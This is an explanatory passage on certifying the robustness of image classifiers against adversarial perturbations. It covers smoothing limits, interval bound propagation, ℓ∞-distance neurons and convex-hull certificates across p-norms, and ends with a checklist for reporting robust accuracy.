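For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, certifying the usual Chebyshev budget of 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74. This takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.46, even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and a budget of 4/255, the radius is 6.09 and the standard deviation at least 1.6, which is enough noise to hide the picture.

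A different kind of noise doesn't solve this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered every noise distribution that gives a Chebyshev guarantee for all possible networks. They prove that, for a fixed budget and a fixed lead of the winning label, the typical noise in 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of values. Gaussian noise already grows at that rate, so other distributions can do little better.

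This limit applies to guarantees that must hold "for all possible networks." Smoothing uses only the network's votes, so it has to allow for the most fragile network that could have produced them. Methods that examine the network's weights can do better.

*Interval bound propagation* is the simplest of these. It replaces each channel value with the interval of values that the attacker could give it, then computes the resulting intervals after each layer. If the inputs to a layer have centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, and the layer multiplies them by weights $W$ and adds $b$, the outputs have centres $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $\lvert W\rvert r$. The image is certified if the lowest possible score of the right label is above the highest possible score of every other label. For the four-input classifier with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, a budget of 0.3 gives a half-width of 2.4, which is less than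 the margin of 2.5, so the attacker cannot change the label.

For a single layer, the interval is exact. In a deep network it can be far too wide, because the calculation treats values as independent even when they depend on each other. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, then $a - a$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Researchers therefore train networks to keep the intervals narrow, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

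Another approach builds the distance into the network. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, use units that each compute the Chebyshev distance between their inputs and a stored list of numbers. By the triangle inequality, if no input changes by more than ε, no output does either, however many layers the network has. The predicted label therefore cannot change if its score leads every other score by more than 2ε. Their network is certifiably robust on 35.42% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. No future attack can lower that figure, though it is less than half of the leading robust accuracy in attack tests.

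### One certificate for every p-norm

With the right kind of proof, certificates for two distances can cover all the norms between them. The *convex hull* of two sets is the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, studied the hull of a Manhattan ball of radius $\varepsilon_1$ and a Chebyshev ball of radius $\varepsilon_\infty$. When neither ball contains the other, the hull contains a $p$-norm ball of radius

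$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where α is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. If that ratio is a whole number, the Euclidean radius is simply $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$.

On CIFAR-10, with a Manhattan budget of 12 and a Chebyshev budget of 8/255, the convex hull of the two balls contains a Euclidean ball of radius 0.61, which is more than the usual budget of 0.5. The union of the two balls contains only a Euclidean ball of radius 0.22. Current methods can't certify robustness at a Manhattan budget of 12, but the hull's larger radius is also useful at lower budgets. With budgets of 2 and 2/255, for example, the hull contains a Euclidean ball of radius 0.125.

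A classifier that is safe on both balls need not be safe on their hull. It might fail at a point halfway between a Manhattan change and a Chebyshev change, even though it withstands each change separately. But many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions with flat sides and behave like a linear classifier inside each one. The part of such a region where the classifier gives the right label is convex, so if it contains both balls, it also contains their hull.

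Croce and Hein's training method therefore pushes both the sides of the region and the decision boundary away from each training image, in Manhattan and in Chebyshev distance. Surviving ordinary attacks at a Manhattan budget of 12 and a Chebyshev budget of 8/255 does not prove that a network is robust at a Euclidean budget of 0.61.

The formula doesn't apply to Hamming distance, which isn't a norm. But the box constraint keeps each channel value between 0 and 1, so changing $k$ values gives a Manhattan distance of at most $k$. A certificate for Manhattan distance 12 would therefore also cover any change to four colour pixels, which have three channels each.

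### What a robustness report must state

A reader should be able to repeat the test and compare it with others. That requires more than a percentage and an ε:

| State | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The distance and its formula | A mean squared error isn't a Euclidean distance |
| The counting rule, for Hamming distance | 20 pixels can mean up to 60 channel values |
| The scale and the image size | A budget of 0.5 means something different on values up to 255, or at 224 by 224 pixels |
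| The exact budget, preferably with results at several others | 0.031 and 8/255 differ on 8-bit images, and rankings can change as the budget grows |
| The number of images and the accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy |
| Attack or proof | An attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and a certificate gives a lower one |
| For an attack: its name, version, steps and restarts | A weak search makes a network look robust |
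| For a certificate: the method and, with smoothing, the noise, sample size and confidence level | The guarantee may cover a vote over noisy copies instead of the network itself |
| The training distance, its budget and any extra data | A high score under the training distance may not transfer |
| Results under the distances not used in training | They expose weaknesses that the main result hides |
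| For several distances together: the share of images that withstand all of them | An average can be high when this share is almost zero |

It is essential to name the attack when reporting robust accuracy. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences in 2020 and, for all but one, found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the defences and more than 30 for eight.

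AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. RobustBench lists a network called MeanSparse that scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would put it first on the CIFAR-10 Chebyshev list. An attack adapted to the network's design lowered the score to 73.10% and moved it to second place.

For Wang's network, a short but usable statement would be: "The network was trained under Chebyshev distance at 8/255. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, its robust accuracy was 67.8% at Chebyshev distance 8/255, 70.3% at Euclidean distance 0.5 and 10.4% at Manhattan distance 12. Each figure is the lower result of AutoAttack and a second set of attacks. On all 10,000 test images, robust accuracy was 5.9% when an attacker could change any 20 pixels. None of these accuracies is certified."
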